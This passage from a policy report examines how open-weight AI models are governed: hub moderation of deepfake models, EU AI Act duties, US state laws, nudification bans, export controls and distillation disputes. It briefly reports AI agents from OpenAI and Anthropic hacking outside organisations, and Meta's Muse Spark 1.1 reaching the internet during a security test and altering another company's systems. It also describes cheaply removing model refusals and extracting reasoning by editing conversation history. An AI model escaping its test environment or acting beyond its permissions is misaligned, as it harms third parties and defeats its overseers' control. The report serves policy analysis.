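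The concern grows as hubs become more powerful. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and that users won't need Nvidia's chips. But developers who compete with Nvidia would depend on Nvidia keeping that promise. Payment companies are even harder to hold to account, because the people whose models are taken down aren't their customers.

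This is a good reason for hubs to publish their rules, explain each removal and allow appeals, but it only weakly supports leaving up a model made to generate sexual images of a private person without their consent, since leaving it up is also the hub's decision.

### Removing the wrong models

Automatic moderation would make many mistakes. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort models by their descriptions, and experts who checked a sample found that about 12% of its harmful labels were wrong. If a hub had removed all 23,947 models automatically and the same error rate applied to whole models, about 2,800 would have been removed by mistake.

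Many of the correct labels are for uses that aren't obviously dangerous. Wang and colleagues counted a use as harmful if any of seven hubs prohibited or restricted it, so their total includes adult content that is legal in many countries. About 38% of the models were for uses that might infringe intellectual property, such as imitating cartoon characters. Wang and colleagues also found 1,102 software projects on GitHub that used some of the models. At least 48 were for research or testing, and only 15 were designed for harmful services.

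People can also exploit or evade moderation systems. The makers of 12 models filled their descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases so that a strict hub would delete any copy somebody else uploaded. The names of another 66 models contained disguised sexual or violent words, which would help the models avoid a keyword filter.

Safety researchers benefit from access to altered language models because they study how people remove safeguards and how to restore them. A hub could limit access to verified researchers, since a leak would add little risk when similar models are already easy to find. No research purpose justifies publicly hosting a model made to produce child abuse imagery, and the hub should remove any such model and preserve the evidence for the police.

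### Measuring whether removal reduces harm

Removal would be pointless if every user went elsewhere. Medeiros and colleagues found that the sharing of models and other resources on 4chan rose sharply about two months after Civitai's ban, which may mean that some of the activity moved there. But their data begin on June 9, 2025, after the ban, so the study has no baseline from before it. Medeiros and colleagues still regard Civitai's policy as evidence that hosting services can act effectively and that researchers can measure the result.

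A better study would start before a ban and follow the hub, its rivals, the archives and the forums. If removal ended 1,000 downloads a week on one hub and downloads elsewhere rose by 300, researchers would estimate that about 30% of the activity had moved and the rest had stopped. The true share that moved would probably be higher, because private messages and torrents are hard to count.

Downloads are a poor measure of harm, because one person can make thousands of images with a single model. Researchers could instead count new fake images of people after a hub deletes the models that depict them, and compare that with the count for similar people whose models are still easy to get. If the first group went from 100 new images a month to 60 and the second from 100 to 90, removal would have prevented about 30 a month. Hugging Face's slow removals may have made this comparison possible, if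 it took down some models months before others for reasons unrelated to demand.

Removing files may help mainly by discouraging beginners. Medeiros and colleagues found that 56.3% of the cases in which newcomers began making deepfakes were linked to forum members who shared guides and answered questions. If bans make files harder to find, fewer newcomers should start making deepfakes, even if experienced users continue. Researchers could test this by tracking how many people post their first deepfake each month.

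Private victims need to be counted separately from celebrities. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from 4chan over 41 days in early 2026 and judged that 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities. Earlier studies had put that share at 4.7%, but one of the main sites they covered allowed only celebrities, so part of the increase comes from studying different sites. A ban on models of named people does little for someone whose classmate can make a deepfake with one photo and a general image or video model. To protect that person, a hub would have to act against the adapters that make general models produce sexual images, and many of those adapters also have lawful uses.

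Victims' reports are another measure. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of the images involved AI, and part of the rise may be due to more children learning that they could report them. If the reporting service also asked children which app or website had produced an image, if they knew, the answers could show whether a hub's ban had helped the people it was meant to protect.

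## What duties the law places on developers, modifiers and users

Unlike the rules set by hubs and payment companies, laws apply even to people who never agreed to them. Some laws place duties on a model's developer, regardless of how people later use the model. Others ban particular uses, such as making sexual images of someone without their consent. The European Union has both kinds. In the United States, Congress has not passed a general law on releasing models, so developers are subject to a few state laws and can take part in a voluntary federal review.

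### Who the EU treats as the developer

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the finished products that companies build with them. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a first upload to a public hub as putting a model on the market, even if the model is free. The uploader, not the hub, is then the provider, whatever country they are in.

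The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that many operations. The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, however large it is.

A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company becomes the provider. Meta's terms for the Llama 4 image-and-text models probably don't exclude the EU clearly enough, because they deny European companies a licence but let Europeans use products that contain the models.

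### What an open release excuses

| Duty of the provider | Ordinary general-purpose model | Same model released as open source | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
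| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use already provides much of the transparency the documents are meant to ensure. But weights don't reveal what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright, so the last two documentation duties remain.

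A foreign developer of an exempt model needs no representative in the EU, so the authorities may have nobody there to contact if something goes wrong.

### Licences that restrict use

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. The Commission's examples of terms that disqualify a licence include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, and requiring companies with more than a certain number of users to get extra permission. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences should qualify, but the Llama licence should not, because it requires the largest companies to get Meta's permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify either, because it sets a $20 million revenue threshold for companies that sell access to the model.

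The guidelines are less clear about bans on harmful uses. The Commission first says that a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on credit and on sharing the model under comparable conditions. It then lets developers add specific safety terms for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and not unfairly target particular groups.

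A ban on using a model to build weapons would probably pass this test. The Stable Diffusion licence's ban on all medical advice might not, because it also stops hospitals that would use the model carefully. A model whose licence bans some uses can therefore count as open source under the EU's AI Act but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which most programmers use and which rules out any ban on a field of use.

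Developers may also check the identity of anyone downloading a model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. But a model available only to accredited researchers would hardly be open to "anyone interested", as the guidelines require. A developer keeps the exemption if it sells optional support or hosting, but loses it if it offers the model only on its own website, funded by advertising.

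A developer that loses the exemption must write two sets of documents and appoint a representative. A large company such as Meta can easily afford this, but it matters more to a university or a small firm that wants to publish a model with a few safety restrictions.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

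An open licence doesn't exempt a model above this threshold. The exemption was made because openness provides transparency, and that reasoning doesn't extend to risk. Publishing a model lets outsiders examine it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities before criminals can download it.

Some of the extra duties, however, fit open models badly. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are public. A developer can't report incidents it doesn't know about. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but for an open model that would mean little more than deleting the official copies.

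Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models. The duty to evaluate is therefore probably the most useful one for open models.

### How far enforcement has begun

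The duties for new models started on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models put on the market before August 2, 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, test models, order changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

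The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, is small for this job. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that the office prefers to start with less formal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

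In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Both companies could change or switch off the closed models involved if the AI Office told them to. The case therefore won't show what the office would do about a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

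### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

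For each word fragment (or token) in the training data, training takes about six operations per weight. Two are for running the model, and four are for working out how to correct it. The total is therefore roughly

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Training it on 24 trillion tokens would cross the threshold. A firm that modifies the model would become a provider if it used a third of the original training compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning every weight on a billion tokens of legal documents would use 4.2 × 10^20 operations, about 0.02% of what would make the firm a provider. The firm would need 5 trillion tokens to reach that amount.

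A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The firm would reach the lower threshold with about 79 billion tokens. A developer that keeps its training details secret can therefore make its model legally riskier to modify.

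Modifiers who pass the threshold only have to document their own changes and the data they added, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case they take on all the duties for such a model. The European Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today but expects more will as companies spend more on adapting models.

### What the one-third rule leaves out

The rule spares hospitals, universities and small firms a lot of paperwork. But the changes that matter most for misuse are among those that need the least compute. The longest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about 300 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion. That is 0.05% of the original training, or 0.16% of the rule's threshold. Removing refusals takes far less training. Compressing a model or averaging two models needs hardly any, so people who do either also stay under the threshold.

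Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. Removing a model's refusals takes less training than many harmless projects do, so a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover thousands of those projects. A rule based on what a modification does could separate them, but somebody would have to test each modified version.

The European Commission's underlying test is whether a change is significant, which could in principle cover a modification that takes little computing power but makes a model much more dangerous. In its FAQ, though, the Commission says modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. That suggests it is unlikely to pursue smaller changes. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act requires.

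The Act may also not cover someone who uploads an altered model as a hobby, because it applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A model can meet that condition even if it is free.

The Commission makes those who modify a model extensively responsible because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such changes would affect the risk. But developers can easily foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals, so the same reasoning puts some responsibility on them. The developer of a model with systemic risk should therefore include that possibility in its risk assessment, which is a good legal argument for testing a maliciously altered copy before release.

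Companies that put an open model into a product have separate duties. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have needed a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers also have to put machine-readable marks on generated content. A tutoring company has to do this whether it rents a closed model or runs an open one, but someone making fake news reports at home can leave the marks out.

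### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Chae and colleagues note that it applies mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The model in the example above used about 6% of that.

The law treats open and closed models alike and doesn't prohibit publishing weights. It requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but this doesn't extend to weights that anyone can download. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Meta, Google and Alibaba are well above that threshold, but a start-up below it could publish an equally capable model under lighter requirements.

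New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue figure and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Audits could be especially useful for open models if auditors check whether a developer tested the model without its safeguards before publishing it, though an audit after publication could only help with the next model.

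The three laws do little about people who fine-tune or use a model. States will also find it hard to enforce the laws against a Chinese developer with no American office, even if Americans use its models every day.

### The federal review that leaves out open weights

The federal government's voluntary review reportedly excludes open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to lobbying against restrictions on Chinese open models by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from safety testing.

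During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, publishing the weights would spare the newer model a review, although Meta would have much less control over it.

Because people can remove an open model's safeguards, reviewers have reason to test the model with those safeguards already removed. This is a better reply to the common objection that testing removable safeguards is pointless than the one MacCarthy gives. He replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, although the providers of those models can at least withdraw an altered version.

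MacCarthy wants the review to become mandatory and would ban models that fail it. American law could stop hubs and cloud companies from supplying such a model, but not people who already had a copy or got one abroad. The review of an open model would therefore have to come before publication. MacCarthy argues that the present system is less voluntary than it sounds, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other intervention.

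### The EU ban on nudification tools

Laws against particular uses apply regardless of how much computing power was used to train a model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans began to apply on December 2, 2026.

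Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions of the ban. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make such material, or if making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", achievable "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the law by using a system to make such material. INHOPE, a network of hotlines that handle reports of abuse material, stresses in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that this isn't a blanket ban on image generators. For abuse material, the law also allows a defence under national law that can cover police investigations and authorised testing.

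The ban clearly covers a website that offers to undress people in photos, whether it runs an open or a closed model. It also covers a general image service if users can easily get such pictures and the company has done too little to prevent it. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, notes that the Act's usual exemption for open source doesn't apply to banned systems. A person who alters a general model and offers a finished system for making this material may therefore be covered. It is much less certain that the ban covers somebody who publishes only a model, because it applies to AI systems and it isn't obvious that sharing weights counts as supplying one.

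This uncertainty matters because most deepfake models on the hubs are adapters, which do nothing without a larger model. The authorities will have to decide whether an adapter is a system or part of one, and whether adding an adapter to a general image model is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the developer of the general model is probably safe. Otherwise, that developer may need safeguards that still work after an adapter is added, which nobody knows how to build reliably. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027.

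The new ban may not cover private users. Alexandersson writes that it does, but the ban calls users "deployers", and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 defines that term to exclude personal, non-professional activity. If that definition still applies, a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may be outside the ban, and the victim would have to rely on national criminal law.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, but Jarovsky explains that small and medium-sized ones face whichever is lower. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, so the threat of closure may deter its owners more than the fine.

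### Who will enforce it

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of such apps.

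*EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that, a week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. They found manipulated sexual images of eight of the women. For another 22 members, they found pages that put a biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. Most of the harm is on small sites, many of them outside the EU, while the strictest European duties apply to the largest platforms. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models, and want payment companies, hosts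 and domain registrars to have duties too.

A pending EU law may apply to some people who adapt models. According to INHOPE, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in June 2026 to update the criminal law on child sexual abuse, including rules on AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce abuse material. They still have to formally adopt the update, and each country then has to write it into national law.

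### American law on intimate images

The main American law on this subject, the Take It Down Act of 2025, focuses on publication. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain now has a 48-hour limit too, while the EU rules set no fixed deadline, as Shultz and colleagues point out.

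The Act works the same way for open and closed models, and a victim doesn't need to know which model someone used. But it doesn't ban the tools, and it applies only after someone has published an image or threatened to. By then other people may have saved copies, and the victim usually has to find the image and report it.

### Whom each kind of law reaches, and when

Suppose a company publishes a general image model, someone else adapts it to make sexual images, a website offers the adapted model to customers, and one customer posts a fake image of a colleague.

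| Stage | Laws about models | Laws about uses |
|---|---|---|
| The company prepares its release | EU duties, including a risk assessment if the model has systemic risk | The EU ban may require safeguards if the company also offers a finished system |
| The stranger adapts the model | Usually nothing, because the change uses too little computing power | The EU ban may apply if the result counts as a system |
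| The website offers it to customers | Rules on labelling and marking | The EU ban clearly applies |
| The customer makes the image | Nothing | The EU ban may apply, depending on how it treats private use |
| The customer posts the image | Nothing | American law makes this a crime and requires removal within 48 hours |

Laws about models apply early, to a small number of companies that are easy to find and have money to lose, but they reach almost nobody who later modifies, hosts or uses the models. Laws about uses can reach modifiers, websites and users, and they cover the use of models published before the law existed. But the authorities have to identify the offender, who may be anonymous or abroad. The EU ban is unusual because it targets the tool as well as the image, so an authority can act against a website before it has any victims.

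For biological weapons, punishing misuse would come too late, so the developer's duties before release matter more. In the EU, those duties depend first on an estimate of the computation used to train the model. A developer that trains an open model with slightly less than 10^25 operations doesn't have to notify the Commission or test the model for dangerous abilities. The Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk, but it may not learn of a reason to do so until the weights are public.

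## Whether export controls and bans can work

Governments can also use trade law to restrict open models, but the measures they are considering do very different things. For example, a rule that stops an American company from publishing a model does not affect one that a Chinese company has already published.

| Measure | What it forbids | Who must comply | How the authorities could find a breach | What people can still do once copies exist |
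|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on weights | Sending weights abroad, or publishing them, without a licence | The developer and anyone else who holds the weights | Publication is obvious, but a private transfer is hard to spot | Copy, change and run the model |
| Blacklisting a developer | Supplying the company with controlled goods, software or technology | Suppliers, including foreign ones that handle American products | Customs records, checks on chip buyers, tip-offs | Download and use the company's models |
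| Ban on use at home | Running or distributing the model in the country | Companies, hubs, hosts and perhaps private users | Easy at hubs, hard inside companies, almost impossible on home computers | Run the model secretly or abroad |
| Bar on government contracts | Selling the government products that contain the model | Agencies and their contractors | Contractors' declarations, audits, whistle-blowers | Use the model for every other customer |

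### Controlling weights before publication

American export rules cover technology as well as goods, but they generally exclude information that anyone can obtain, such as a published paper. To control open models, the government would have to require a licence before publication.

A US rule issued in January 2025 would have capped computing power abroad and required a licence to export closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted open weights. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in Gomes). It dropped the whole rule that May. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, indicated that the administration opposed export controls on open models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

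The June 2026 order against Anthropic extended American export controls from chips to an AI model for the first time, according to Lawfare. It relied on treating online use of a model as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog gives two reasons to doubt this: the Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it had written that "merely seeing an item briefly" need not count as a release of technology. Sending someone the weights is more clearly an export, because the recipient gets the technology itself. A control on unpublished weights would avoid the essay's objection, but requiring a licence to publish them would still raise the free-speech question.

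Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Since a file that thousands of people have downloaded is not a chokepoint, the best candidates are probably unpublished weights and the chips a developer needs to train its next model.

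There is some evidence that chip controls affect developers' plans. In November 2026 the United States announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The same week, Moonshot AI scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was large for an AI developer, since training a leading open model costs an estimated $200 million.

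Losing those chips may delay Moonshot's next model, but it doesn't affect Kimi K3, and any delay holds back harmless abilities as much as dangerous ones. The loss could also encourage open release, if Webster is right that companies short of chips publish their models because they can't serve every customer. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

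### Blacklisting developers

Suppliers need a licence to provide certain American goods, software or technology to the foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. For the companies the department added in November 2026, this requirement covers everything subject to American export rules, and officials will normally refuse a licence.

| Developer | Position on the Entity List |
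|---|---|
| Z.ai | Listed since January 2025, under its older name, Zhipu |
| Alibaba | One subsidiary, Apex in Singapore, listed in November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | A government committee approved a listing in 2025, but the department had not published it by June 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | The Treasury secretary raised the possibility in July 2026, but no listing had followed by mid-October |

The November rule added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the US Entity List, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" that the seven would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not allege that any had done so. Alibaba called the listing of its Singapore subsidiary, Apex, "erroneous", denied diverting chips and promised to "seek all legal avenues",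 according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026).

The department can therefore act before it has proof, but politics can hold it back. Miami Herald's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the administration delayed listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By June the Entity List had not been updated since the previous October, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). Frontado's *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (2026) reported that the government put Alibaba on a separate list of "Chinese military companies" that month. That list mainly affects business with the Pentagon.

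Listing a company does little to restrict its models, as Z.ai's record shows. It published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 while it was on the list, which restricts what Americans can supply to Z.ai but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. Nvidia published a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). The listing may still have slowed Z.ai, which might have trained stronger models if it could have bought American chips freely.

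Treasury sanctions can go further, because they can forbid Americans to pay a company or do business with it. They could stop the revenue-sharing deals that Moonshot is negotiating with American cloud companies. Their effect on someone who downloads a model for free is less clear.

### The dispute over distillation

The threat against Moonshot arose from a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Uren reported.

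China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but called distillation widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the ministry meant that Chinese companies distil only their own or each other's models.

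According to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. This is evidence that some companies distilled American models, but it doesn't show how much they gained. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, so Ball had no commercial reason to play down the accusation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and he expects it to matter less as training methods change.

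The dates are another reason to doubt that copying Fable 5, as Moonshot allegedly did, accounts for most of what Kimi K3 can do. Because of the June shutdown, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot presented K3. That was long enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, but Moonshot could have collected answers from older American models for much longer.

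Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes how the company stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, added a system that detects bulk collection, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic reported in October that these measures had cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. If Chinese developers relied heavily on extracted reasoning, their next models should fall further behind. But the new restrictions on chips could have the same effect, so the result will be harder to interpret.

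David Sacks has suggested that such defences make government action less urgent. They are also better timed than a blacklisting, because they can stop a rival from collecting the answers. Blacklisting Moonshot now would not remove anything Kimi K3 has already learned.

### Banning a model at home

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open models would look like, whether a government could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty.

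A government could order hubs and cloud companies to stop supplying a model, forbid companies to use it, or forbid anyone to possess it. Each of these bans would be harder to enforce than the one before. Officials could find a model on Hugging Face in minutes. Companies can rename and adapt a model before building it into a product, so officials would have to inspect a company's servers or hear from an employee to find it inside a customer service system. They would have almost no chance of finding it on a criminal's computer.

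MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". This is slightly too strong, because a ban would also inconvenience unskilled misusers who depend on a hub or hosting company. But it would hardly stop skilled attackers, which is another reason for the safety review MacCarthy wants before publication.

An American ban would also affect other countries' sovereignty. If it covered distribution, Hugging Face, an American company, would have to remove banned models for foreign users too. Singapore could keep running the copy of Qwen that its national model is built on, but governments that wanted newer versions would need a hub outside American control, and the obvious one, ModelScope, is Chinese. A ban intended to reduce Chinese influence could therefore make some countries more dependent on China.

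### Who would pay for a ban

Uren opposes an outright ban because Chinese open models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in security work. A small security firm might be able to afford regular simulated attacks with DeepSeek V4-Pro but not with Claude Opus, which cost about 70 times as much per attempt in AISI's tests.

An American open model could fill some of the gap, but the House committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative at the price and performance customers want. Banning Chinese models before such an alternative exists would hurt small firms most. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on December 2 to preserve access to open models because they lower costs in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

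Brookings compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese cars took over markets elsewhere. It also expects other countries to retaliate. The comparison is useful for trade but less so for safety, because it leaves out the risk that people will use a model for crimes such as hacking a bank. Brookings also wrote on August 10 that people who wanted restrictions offered little or no evidence of a threat to national security. That was before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 and seven weeks before the South Korean bank breaches. The evidence for a threat is stronger now, but this doesn't make a ban easier to enforce.

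### Keeping models out of government work

The main recommendations in the House committees' report are narrower than a general ban. Smalley counts 12 in total. They include:

- starting a national programme to build American open models
- setting a standard for recording where a model came from
- requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
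- testing Chinese models systematically

The committees also want the government to share information about threats, punish illicit distillation and work with allies on lasting rules.

A bar on government contracts would be hard to enforce without a bill of materials that lists the models in a product. An agency that bought a programming tool like Cursor might not know it contained a Chinese model. A supplier could leave the model off the list, but it would risk losing its contracts if an auditor or employee revealed the omission. That threat is serious only for companies that sell to the government.

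Zhou describes two proposals in Congress, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models or software built on them. Agencies would also have to remove any they already use, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

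A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply only to the Defense Department. It names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

That definition would prevent a supplier from getting around the rule by renaming a Chinese model, but it could also cover many other models. Nvidia's compressed GLM-5.2 would presumably count. The small model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers might count too, although its base is American. Inspectors could identify the Nvidia version by comparing its weights with the original's. But a distilled model's weights may have nothing in common with those of the model it learned from, so inspectors would have to rely on the developer's records.

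These rules could also affect companies' private customers. Zhou expects government suppliers and firms in regulated industries to reduce their use of Chinese models as a precaution. A software company that sells one product to both the army and private businesses would probably remove a Chinese model for all its customers rather than maintain two versions.

Keeping Chinese models out of government systems can protect those systems from hidden faults and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the same models.

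### China's draft controls

China has more direct power over the supply of open models than the United States does, because Chinese companies publish most of the capable ones. On October 16, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft AI export rules exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

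The exemption means that foreigners could keep using the Chinese models they already have, which Beijing couldn't take back anyway. A new model is not yet public, so if it fell under one of the 23 categories, its developer would apparently need a licence before publishing the weights. Beijing could then stop the release before publication, the only point at which stopping it works. A breach would be easy to see, and the company responsible would be within reach of Chinese authorities. The effect of the licence requirement depends on whether officials use the simplified process to examine a model's dangers or approve applications automatically.

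The Chinese draft controls the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, treated online access as an export. Under the Chinese draft, a foreign company could lose the right to run a new model on its own servers but still rent access to it from the developer. This would make misuse easier to monitor, but it would also make foreign customers dependent on the developer, which open models are supposed to prevent.

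The list was still a draft in October. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal fits the position Webster described in August, when he noted that a Chinese regulation on generative AI requires "equal emphasis on development and security".

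### Acting alone and acting together

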